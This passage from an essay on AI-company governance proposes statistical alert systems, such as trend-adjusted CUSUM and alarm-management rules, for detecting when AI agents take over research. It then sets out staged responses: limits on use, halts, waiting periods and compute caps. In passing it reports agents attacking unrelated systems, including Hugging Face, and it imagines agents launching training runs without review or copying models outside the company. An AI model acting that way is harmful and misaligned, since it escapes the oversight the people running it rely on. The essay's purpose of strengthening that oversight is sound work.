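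CUSUM has a good theoretical basis. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) cites Lorden's proof that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any test with the same average time to a false alarm. But the proof assumes that the tester knows how readings will behave after the change, and nobody knows this for automated AI research. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that small changes take longer to detect than large ones. If an onset shifted the average reading by a quarter of a standard deviation instead of one, CUSUM with a limit of 4 would take an average of 74 readings to detect it.

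### Testing departures from a trend

CUSUM also needs a constant normal value to compare readings with, which an AI company doesn't have because its unaided share rises in most months. Wheeler (2022), a specialist in quality control, points out that CUSUM assumes a process is already running predictably. If a company tested the raw unaided share against last spring's average, the usual growth alone would trigger an alarm within a few months.

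The company should instead forecast the trend and apply the test to the difference between each reading and the forecast. Suppose it starts from OpenAI's March figure of 23% and expects the log-odds to rise by 0.15 a month, as in the lead-time calculation. The typical error in a monthly reading is also 0.15, or about three percentage points. Now suppose growth doubles. Leaving out random noise, with k at 0.5 and h at 4, the test goes as follows:

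| Month | Forecast | Reading | Gap in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 29% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 29% | 35% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 32% | 42% | 3 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes in the third month, sooner than the earlier table would suggest, because the gap keeps widening. It would have come in the fifth month if growth had risen by only half, and in the fourteenth if growth had risen by a tenth. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software for calculating such delays with noise included.

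A fixed alert level would have been slower here. That calculation put the level at 62%, for a threshold of 80% and a response that takes six months. With growth doubled, the monthly reading first exceeds 62% in month six, less than three months before it reaches the threshold. The CUSUM alarm leaves between five and six months, which is nearly enough time for the response.

The company still needs the fixed level, because CUSUM detects only growth that is faster than forecast. If the unaided share follows the forecast exactly, every gap is zero and the running total never rises, even as the share passes 80%. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the company should recalculate the fixed level with the new growth rate, which may show that the fixed-level alert should already have gone off.

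The forecast can also cause errors. If the company updates it every month with the latest readings, it will gradually rise with any acceleration and hide it. It is better to keep the forecast unchanged for perhaps six months at a time, but it can still be wrong from the start. If its slope is 10% too low, the gaps will look exactly like a 10% acceleration, and the test will raise an alarm in month 14 even though nothing has changed.

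The published delays also apply only when errors are unrelated from one reading to the next, and real readings won't fully meet that condition. For example, the unaided share may jump when researchers get a new model and stay high until the next model arrives. Several high readings in a row would then be more common than the test allows for, causing more false alarms than the table shows.

### Calibrating without past onsets

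AI companies have almost no history from which to set alert levels, whereas a factory can set its alarms using its own records. Anthropic is the only company known to have declared a threshold for automated AI research met, and even the date of that crossing is unclear. Data from before the crossing are also limited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that the field lacks real-time indicators of rapid capability gains, and Chan and colleagues note that most existing data consist of capability benchmarks.

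The false-alarm rate is the easiest figure to estimate because every ordinary month provides some evidence, but that evidence builds up slowly. If an indicator gives no false alarms in ten monthly readings, its true rate could still be as high as 26% a month (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With no false alarms in 43 weekly readings, the limit falls to about 7% a week. Both limits assume the company knows that the readings came from ordinary periods, which Anthropic could hardly say of its own 2026 data.

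Companies can't directly measure the 90% detection rate, the 3% chance of onset or the harm from a missed onset, so they have to use substitutes.

A company can backtest its alarm rules on data from 2026, using only what it knew at each date, to see when they would have gone off. One test case is the acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's capability index, starting in October 2025. With one score a month and a typical error of three points, as assumed earlier, CUSUM with a limit of 4 would have raised an alarm after about six months, around April 2026. If the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, the alarm would have taken about a year.

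This is encouraging, but it is one acceleration at one company, and its size is uncertain. It is also easy to choose an indicator in hindsight because it happened to rise at the right time. A company can partly guard against this by choosing its rules with data from the first half of the year and testing them on the second half, or by testing the rules on smaller events that it didn't use to design them.

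**Simulated onsets** can show how the alarms would perform in cases that haven't occurred. The company takes real readings from a quiet period, adds an artificial rise starting in a randomly chosen week, and records how long the alarms take to go off. By repeating this a thousand times for each kind of rise, it can estimate how often the alarms would leave enough time to respond. The simulations should include a sudden jump with a new model, a slow acceleration, and a case in which AI takes over the last human bottleneck while the average barely moves. The company can also run a real test by letting agents run an isolated project for a month and checking whether the indicators register the change.

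Simulations give the only practical estimate of the detection rate, but they cover only the onsets that their designers imagined. An alarm that catches 90% of simulated onsets in time could catch a much smaller share of real ones. Simulations give stronger evidence for rejecting an alarm, because one that misses most simulated onsets will probably miss real ones too.

**Expert estimates.** Neither of these methods can show how bad a miss would be, so people have to estimate it. In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) warns that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state how they weigh the two errors, or are unaware of how they do so. A concrete question may help. To estimate how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, a company could ask its managers and outside experts how many unnecessary three-month preparations they would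 accept to avoid one late response.

People will disagree about how many times worse a missed onset is than a false alarm, but this may not change what the company should do. Suppose their answers range from 10 to 200. Someone who said 10 should act when the probability of onset exceeds 9%, and someone who said 200 should act when it exceeds 0.5%. After an alert from the single indicator described earlier, the probability is 36%, so all of them should act. After a month without an alert, it is 0.3%, so none of them should.

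Disagreement matters more for disruptive responses. If a missed onset is only twice as harmful as an unnecessary halt to training, the company should halt when the probability of onset exceeds 33%. An alert that puts the probability at 36% barely exceeds that threshold. If the indicator's true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the probability would be 32% and the company should keep training. For a decision like that, the company would do better to wait for a second indicator from a different source.

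## Keeping alerts few enough to be acted on

A company can set every alert level sensibly and still get more alerts than its staff can investigate. Refineries and chemical plants had this problem after computerised control systems made adding an alarm almost free.

### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. While operators tried to bring the plant back to normal, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The excess overfilled a drum that catches liquid in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A corroded pipe beyond the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

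HSE's investigators found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The priorities didn't help them choose which alarms to act on, because 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the system had high priority, including many that were only informational. The operators missed the warning that the flare drum was too full.

The alarms were one of several causes of the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. But the problem developed over about five hours, so operators who understood what was happening would have had time to stop it.

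### What counts as an alarm

Two sets of rules followed. The first is Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The second is a standard with an American version, ISA-18.2, and an international one, IEC 62682.

Under these rules, an alarm must signal something abnormal that needs a timely response. IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not be alarms. The operator also needs a defined response, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that there must be enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

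A team from several disciplines has to review each proposed alarm against the plant's general policy, decide its priority and record the reason for having it, a process the industry calls rationalisation. In older plants it is often unclear why an alarm exists. Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests that a plant whose system is basically sound can start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off often and for no good reason. If the priorities are badly out of balance, as they were at Milford Haven, the plant needs the full review.

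The same guidance brings together the numerical limits:

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a long time, such as 24 hours) | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
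| Alarms that switch on and off repeatedly or only briefly | None | More than 5 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Far from the target |

The average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, gives an operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond before the next alarm arrives. The Milford Haven operators were getting alarms at 25 times this standard's maximum rate for a short peak.

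Many plants miss these targets by a wide margin. *Facts at your Fingertips*, from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, describes thousands of alarms a day as common in the chemical industry. The targets are also partly conventional. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* accepts up to 288 alarms a day and calls for action only above 432, and Chemical Engineering notes that the published targets still need more research on how operators perform.

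Stanton, Harrison and colleagues found in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that efforts to reduce alarms had been less successful than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. A plant can avoid some of that loss by removing an alarm but keeping the reading on a display. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that good alarms depend on making the right choices rather than on reaching a particular number of alarms.

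### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People respond less to alarms when there are too many or when most need no action, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Most of the detailed evidence comes from hospitals, although the field still has no agreed definition of the term (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*).

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

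Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether needless alarms slow people's responses. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours using cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward, called for any action. They measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with how many needless alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

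| Needless alarms in the past two hours | Modelled response, intensive care | Modelled response, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The result fits alarm fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. On the ward, the median response was no slower in the busiest group (8.3 minutes) than in the quietest (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes in the busiest group, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest.

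A larger study at the hospital covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to the important alarms in less than a minute on average, which suggests that they were very good at predicting which ones mattered. Some slow responses may therefore reflect good judgment rather than fatigue.

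Repetition seems to matter as well as volume. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, whose software reminded them about vaccines, tests and other recommended care. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

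These are comparisons between clinicians, so they can't show that repetition caused the lower response. A clinician who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March may have had the same reason in June. Ancker and colleagues also found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders, although an earlier study of alerts about clinical trials had found a fall from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

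It is also unclear how well hospitals can fix the problem. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and concluded that units could be made quieter, but that nobody had established which measures work best or whether the improvements last.

### Fourteen indicators at once

An AI company that tracked all 14 of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose would have far fewer alerts than a hospital, but still too many. Suppose each indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, the rate used in the previous section. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

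1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

The company would have at least one false alert in about half of months, and an average of 8.4 false alerts a year. If an onset has a 3% chance of starting in any month, about 23 false alerts would come before the first real one. Indicators that share a source of error would go off together, so the false alerts would fall in fewer months, but the yearly total would be the same.

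How many alerts a team can handle depends on how long each one takes to investigate. A plant operator needs about ten minutes, but the earlier lead-time example allowed a month to confirm a reading. At that pace, one team can handle about one alert a month. False alarms from 14 indicators would take up 70% of the team's time, and in 15% of months there would be two or more.

One remedy is to make every alert level stricter, but the indicators would then miss many more onsets. Cutting the chance of any false alert to 5% a month would require each indicator to have a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.37%. With the bell curves used earlier, each indicator would then catch 59% of onsets instead of 90%.

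It is better to decide which of the 14 indicators need an alert at all. The capital share of research spending is worth recording, but it is hard to name anything a company should do within two weeks in response to a rise from 80% to 83%. The same is true of headcount. Both measures belong in a regular report, where people can still look them up. If the company keeps alerts only for the six indicators paired in the table of leading and lagging measures, the chance of a false alert falls to 26% a month, and the chance of two or more in the same month is only 3%.

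If a company has six alerts, the plants' 5% share for high priority comes to less than one alert. The company could reserve top priority for a single alert, such as a forecast that it will cross the threshold before it can respond.

Some people at an AI company do face as many alarms as operators at industrial plants. In an invented example, monitoring software flags one in every thousand actions by agents, which take 200,000 actions a day. Reviewing the resulting 200 flags at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. The plants' alarm limits are a reasonable starting point for these reviewers, though the IChemE Safety Centre warns that industries without large central control rooms should adjust the figures.

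### Quieting a single indicator

An indicator that hovers around its alert level can set off repeated alerts about the same event. Operators of industrial plants call this chattering. The table shows invented weekly readings of internal inference as a percentage of customer use, with an alert level of 15%.

| Week | Reading | One level | Separate level for clearing | Separate level and two readings in a row |
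|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 15.1% | New alert | New alert | – |
| 3 | 14.8% | Clears | Open | – |
| 4 | 15.2% | New alert | Open | – |
| 5 | 14.7% | Clears | Open | – |
| 6 | 15.3% | New alert | Open | – |
| 7 | 15.6% | Open | Open | New alert |
| 8 | 14.9% | Clears | Open | Open |
| 9 | 15.4% | New alert | Open | Open |
| 10 | 15.8% | Open | Open | Open |
| 11 | 14.1% | Clears | Open | Open |
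| 12 | 12.8% | – | Can clear | Can clear |

Setting separate levels for triggering and clearing an alert reduces repeat alerts. For example, with a single level, staff receive four alerts in twelve weeks. If the alert goes off at 15% but can't clear until the reading falls below 13%, they receive one. Industrial plants define an alarm flood in the same way: it begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

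The last column also sets a **minimum duration** by requiring two readings in a row at 15% or above. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms resolved without staff silencing them. A short delay removes many alarms of this kind. If weekly errors were independent, a 5% chance of one false reading would mean a 0.25% chance of two in a row. The benefit is smaller in practice because a mistake in the logs may last for weeks.

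The minimum duration also delays the alert, by five weeks here and by one week even in a steady rise. For an indicator that the company reads monthly, the delay would take up at least one of the six months needed for the response, so the rule suits only indicators that are read frequently. A single very high reading, say 18%, should trigger the alert immediately. A minimum duration also makes no sense for events such as an agent gaining permission to launch large training runs.

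Agent runtime, tokens and internal inference may all jump in the same week when researchers get a new model. If the three figures come from the same logs, they should produce one alert that lists all three readings. Alerts from different sources should stay separate so that the committee can see when the sources agree.

**Suppression.** Sometimes a company knows that a reading will be wrong, for example while it moves its logs to a new system that temporarily counts some sessions twice. In an industrial plant, an operator can "shelve" such an alarm for a limited time, after which the system restores it automatically. The time limit matters because people forget to turn alarms back on or choose to leave them off. Drew and colleagues describe clinicians who permanently disabled alarms that bothered them, and cite official warnings about deaths after staff had silenced monitors.

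A company should therefore require every suppression to have a reason, an end date and a named owner, and should list it where the risk committee can see it. The owner shouldn't be someone whose project the alert might delay. While the alert is off, the owner should arrange a substitute measurement, such as a weekly audit of a few dozen tasks. If the new logs still don't work by the end date, the alert comes back on and the committee decides whether to extend the suppression.

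### When alerts are rare

The comparison with plants and hospitals is limited. An operator may face hundreds of alarms a day, but a risk committee may get perhaps a few a quarter, so its members will not be too overwhelmed to notice one. They also have little basis for guessing which alerts they can ignore, because they may never have seen a real onset, whereas a nurse learns from thousands of alarms which ones matter.

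The greater danger is probably that people get used to alerts. Suppose 36% of alerts are true, as with the single indicator in the previous section. There would still be about an 11% chance that the first five were all false. After more than a year of investigations that found nothing, a committee would be tempted to treat the sixth alert as routine, even though it would be as likely to be true as the first.

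Before the 1998 explosion that killed two workers at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators had 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. The plant also habitually ran beyond the levels at which its alarms went off. Overload explains part of this, but people had also learned to expect no harm from passing an alarm level. A committee can learn the same thing even if it gets only four alerts a year.

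A company can also raise the alert level each time the reading reaches it. Suppose the ratio of internal to customer use is growing by 5% a month, and after each alert the committee decides the level was too cautious and raises it by a fifth. The level goes from 15% to 18%, then to 21.6% and 25.9%. Each change might look reasonable by itself, but the company has four alerts in less than a year and acts on none of them, and by the fourth the ratio is 73% higher than at the first.

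Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this is justified. Anthropic's tests had become less informative by the time it dropped its lower threshold for entry-level research work, but a company that dropped a threshold only because it was inconvenient could say the same about its own tests.

A few rules would make this kind of drift harder. The company shouldn't change a level while its alert is open. It should also test any proposed level on the past year's readings, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for plants, and record which alerts would have disappeared. If one of those alerts led to a useful discovery, the new level is probably too high. Each alert should end in a written decision, even if it is to do nothing. After three decisions in a row to do nothing about the same indicator, the committee should either repair the indicator or explain why it still trusts it.

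### An alert record

One page per alert can hold its justification and its history. The example below continues the twelve weeks of readings, and everything in it is invented, including the names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Internal inference as a percentage of customer use |
| Reason for having it | A lasting rise suggests that agents are taking over research work, possibly before the pace of research changes |
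| Source and frequency | Computing logs, every Monday |
| Goes off at | 15% in two readings in a row, or 18% in one |
| Clears at | Below 13%, once the owner has explained the fall |
| Grouped with | Agent runtime and tokens, which come from the same logs |
| Priority | Medium |
| First response | Check the logs, model efficiency and customer demand, and audit 30 finished tasks |
| Deadline | Ten working days |
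| Cost of responding late | Less of the six months needed to install safeguards |
| Owner and deputy | Ana Ruiz, research operations; Tom Keller, security |
| Known false causes | Double-counted sessions; a fall in customer demand |
| Suppression | Four weeks at most, with a weekly audit as a substitute; only the risk committee can extend it |
| Went off | Week 7, at 15.6% |
| Finding | Logs correct and customer use flat; internal use up by a fifth since autumn, mostly from agents running experiments |
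| Decision | Week 9: the risk committee accepts the alert as real |
| Later entries | Week 12: 12.8% after a change to a more efficient model; agents' workload unchanged, so the alert stays open |
| Last change to the levels | None since the company introduced the alert |
| Next review | Week 13 |

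## Deciding in advance what each alert triggers

The risk committee in the invented alert record accepted its alert as real in week 9, but the record has no entry for what should happen next. If the committee waits until then to discuss its options, the discussion uses up lead time, and everyone present knows whose project will suffer. Industries that handle dangerous materials settle most of these questions beforehand.

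### Separate layers in a process plant

A process plant has several layers of protection, each there in case the previous one fails. In an example with invented levels, a tank normally runs half full. At 80% an alarm sounds, and the operator should reduce the flow. At 90% an automatic system closes the inlet valve, whatever the operator is doing. If the tank overflows anyway, the site's emergency plan assigns people to fight any fire, clear the area and warn the neighbours.

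The layers should share as little equipment as possible. If the alarm and the shutdown system use the same level sensor, one stuck sensor disables both. An automatic shutdown also protects against the operators' reluctance to stop, which was one of the problems at Milford Haven.

An AI company can separate its layers too. The software that controls access to models shouldn't depend on the session logs that produce the alerts, and the people who can withdraw access shouldn't all work on the project that would lose it. The company also needs an emergency plan for when both layers fail, such as when an agent has already copied a model to computers outside the company.

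### Set readings and set actions at nuclear plants

US nuclear power plants go further and attach a set response to each level of seriousness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has four emergency classes, from least to most serious: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. NRC's *Emergency Classification* groups events by their consequences and by the response they call for inside and outside the plant.

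Each nuclear plant's emergency plan lists the readings that trigger each emergency class. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* calls these "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* gives electrical power as an example. Operators declare an Alert if the plant has only one backup source left, a Site Area Emergency if it loses that source as well, and a General Emergency if it has no power from any source for a prolonged period. They have 15 minutes to declare the class once the readings are available.

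The class then determines what people do. Even for an Unusual Event, the plant notifies federal, state and local officials. At an Alert, according to Matagorda County in Texas, it also activates its emergency response facilities, and officials stand ready in case the problem gets worse. The NRC expects any release of radioactive material during an Alert to be only a fraction of the level in federal guidelines for protecting the public. The response is therefore mostly preparation, and a false Alert does little harm.

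When several conditions apply at once, the most serious one decides the class. Four Unusual Event conditions and one Site Area Emergency condition make a Site Area Emergency, and neither a majority vote nor an average can lower it. Waiting for two indicators out of three to agree only helps to establish whether a reading is real. Once a company has confirmed that agents are launching large training runs without review, normal readings on five other indicators are no reason to respond less.

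Engineers know fairly well what happens to a reactor without power, but nobody knows as much about what happens when AI agents do 62% of a certain kind of task. An AI company's triggers will therefore be cruder than a nuclear plant's, and the company will have to revise them more often.

### Four stages for a research organisation

The scheme below adapts these ideas to an AI company. The deadlines are suggestions, chosen to fit the six-month response used in earlier examples.

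| | Stage 1: closer measurement | Stage 2: independent confirmation | Stage 3: limits on use | Stage 4: halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Any indicator reaches its alert level | Stage 1 finds no false cause, or two indicators from different sources are on alert | Stage 2 confirms the approach, or reaches no conclusion in time | The company expects to cross the threshold before its safeguards are ready, even with the limits |
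| Who decides | Nobody: it starts automatically, and the indicator's owner carries it out | Nobody: it starts automatically, under a reviewer from outside the research teams | It starts automatically, but the risk committee can overrule it in writing | The chief executive or the board's safety committee; either can order it |
| Deadline | Ten working days | Three weeks | In force within one week | Decision within 72 hours; if there is none, training stops until there is |
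| Action | Check the logs, audit more tasks, test the newest checkpoint | Repeat the measurement with other people and data; start on the slowest safeguards | Keep the newest model out of capabilities research, cap that research's computing power, withdraw agents' riskiest permissions | Stop frontier training and all use of AI in capabilities research; continue safety and security work |
| Stepping down | The owner has explained the reading, and the next one is normal | The second measurement is normal: return to stage 1 | The safeguards work, or the expected crossing has moved beyond the response time | The safeguards have passed their tests, and outside evaluators agree: return to stage 3 |

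The first three stages take six weeks, about as long as the earlier timetable allowed for confirmation and a decision. In the invented record, where stage 1 ended in week 9, independent confirmation would run until week 12, and the limits would take effect by week 13. By then, work on the slowest safeguards would have been under way for a month.

Confirmation is worth waiting three weeks for because it can greatly change the estimated probability of an onset. With the single indicator described earlier, 36% of alerts are true. If the second measurement is just as accurate and its errors are independent, a positive result raises the probability to 91%, and a negative result lowers it to 5.5%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, even 5.5% justifies some precautions, so one negative result isn't enough to end the response. A second negative result would lower the probability to 0.6%.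 Stage 2 therefore leads back to stage 1 rather than straight to normal work.

A company should also be able to skip stages. If a new checkpoint is past the threshold on the first test, five weeks of further checks would waste time, and stage 3 should start that day.

### Which stages should start automatically

Stages 1 and 2 should start automatically because they take few resources and the company can easily reverse them. Six indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would start stage 1 needlessly about 3.6 times a year, or roughly seven weeks of checking. A committee that had to approve each check might save some of that work, but after several false alarms it would probably also delay a necessary check.

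Stage 3 is more disruptive, so people need a way to stop it, but its limits should take effect unless someone acts to prevent them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for individual agents. When OpenAI's monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule covers the activity of one group of agents rather than the pace of research, and people still have to carry out the pause, but the same default would work over weeks.

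One way to build in a response to an alert is to let access expire. Research teams could receive each new model for 60 days at a time, with access renewed only if no alert had been confirmed. Nobody would then have to take a tool away from colleagues in the middle of a project.

Stage 4 is different because people should decide whether to halt. A process plant shuts down automatically because a tank can overflow in minutes and a level of 90% means the same thing every time. An AI company usually has weeks to respond, its readings are ambiguous, and a needless halt may do at least half as much harm as a missed onset. The 72-hour limit prevents a deadlocked board from continuing by default.

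A halt can also make the next training run riskier, because researchers keep finding improvements while training is stopped and the next run can use all of them at once. After a halt, the company should go back to stage 3 and test the first new checkpoints more often than usual.

### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best public evidence of what such limits achieve. OpenAI imposed them after a swarm of its agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July it shut down the service in which its training code ran, and later restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning on Astra models before 7 August was meant to test the new safeguards, and on 18 August the largest planned run was still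 on hold.

OpenAI reported that in the week after it moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These figures imply that total use fell by roughly 2%. For every 100 units Astra had been using, 59 disappeared and about 50 reappeared as work on other models. If those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models had been using about 290, so the total fell from about 390 units to a little over 380.

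The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves when the company wants it to work. That is a little harsh, because the restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model in a secure place and seems to have done so. Research may also have slowed by more than 2%, since researchers presumably had reasons for preferring Astra. But restricting one model looks like a weak way to gain time. The figures cover only reinforcement learning over one week, so they can't show how large the shift would be over months.

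OpenAI concluded that any discussion of pace should include what happens to the freed computing power. For stage 3, the company therefore has to decide beforehand where the freed processors will go, for example to safety research or to customers.

### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

Amodei argues in two essays for slowing down without stopping. In September, he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The essay also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

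Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under that limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capabilities research, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Besides trying out its own 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues.

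A waiting period needs no alert, so it still works when every indicator has missed the onset. Fourteen days are enough for stage 1 of the scheme above, while 60 to 90 days would cover the first three stages and leave two to seven weeks for building safeguards. A company could link the waiting period to its alerts by waiting 14 days normally and 90 days once it has confirmed an alert.

When the waiting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts when training ends, researchers could use earlier checkpoints of the same model in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes preventing this by applying the wait to every checkpoint. The developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The auditor could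 make an exception for a specific emergency, such as a harmful model that only the new one could counter.

Critics think these measures are much too small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever Anthropic's staff have found by the time it starts. The waiting periods produce longer delays, provided companies keep them up throughout the period of rapid progress. The table gives the estimated delays, with the last column from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland.

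| Wait before use in research | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None of the estimates comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. They agree partly because they all come from versions of one model, and their stated uncertainty is large. Häggström reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If a point of no return is six more generations of Claude away, and all progress stops during a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits gain 84 days in total.

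There is still a good case for starting small. Lifland supports the 14-day wait partly as practice. A company that has never withheld a new model from its researchers doesn't know which tools will break or who will ask for exceptions, and it is better to find out while the stakes are low. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that its team disagreed about an immediate sharp slowdown but agreed on trying moderate limits right away to learn how to run them.

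The two-to-three-day estimate is also weak evidence of whether the training delay was worthwhile. Anthropic wanted better security around its model weights and better alignment before it trained a stronger model. If the 18,000 fixes included a few serious ones, the delay may have reduced the risk considerably even though it barely changed the date. Counting the delay as six weeks of extra lead time would still be a mistake.

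### A cap on capabilities research

A limit on the total computing power for capabilities research would prevent the kind of shift that OpenAI saw, because work moved to another model would still count toward the limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, far longer than any of the waiting periods above.

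In the example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before the cap. Under the square-root model described earlier, cutting that share to 15% would slow algorithmic progress to about 48% of its previous pace if researchers' labour stayed the same. But the cap also covers the agents that do capabilities research. If all the labour came from agents and fell in proportion, the pace would drop to 23%. The actual figure is probably between the two, since human researchers would still be working.

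A percentage cap weakens as the company grows. If total computing power triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after about 16 months 15% of the total will be as much computing power as 64% was at the start. A company that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as a fixed amount.

To apply the cap, a company would log and classify every job on its processors. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that they have no precise definition. A team could describe its work as safety research to escape the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, since few would give capability gains to competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's best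 and most secret systems, where the results matter most. Any cap also depends on records that outsiders can check, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

A compute cap slows research at once, while a wait before deploying new models matters more when progress is fast, because a two-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two. For stage 3, a cap is the better first step if the company has already built the logging. If it hasn't, it can start withholding the newest model within a week.

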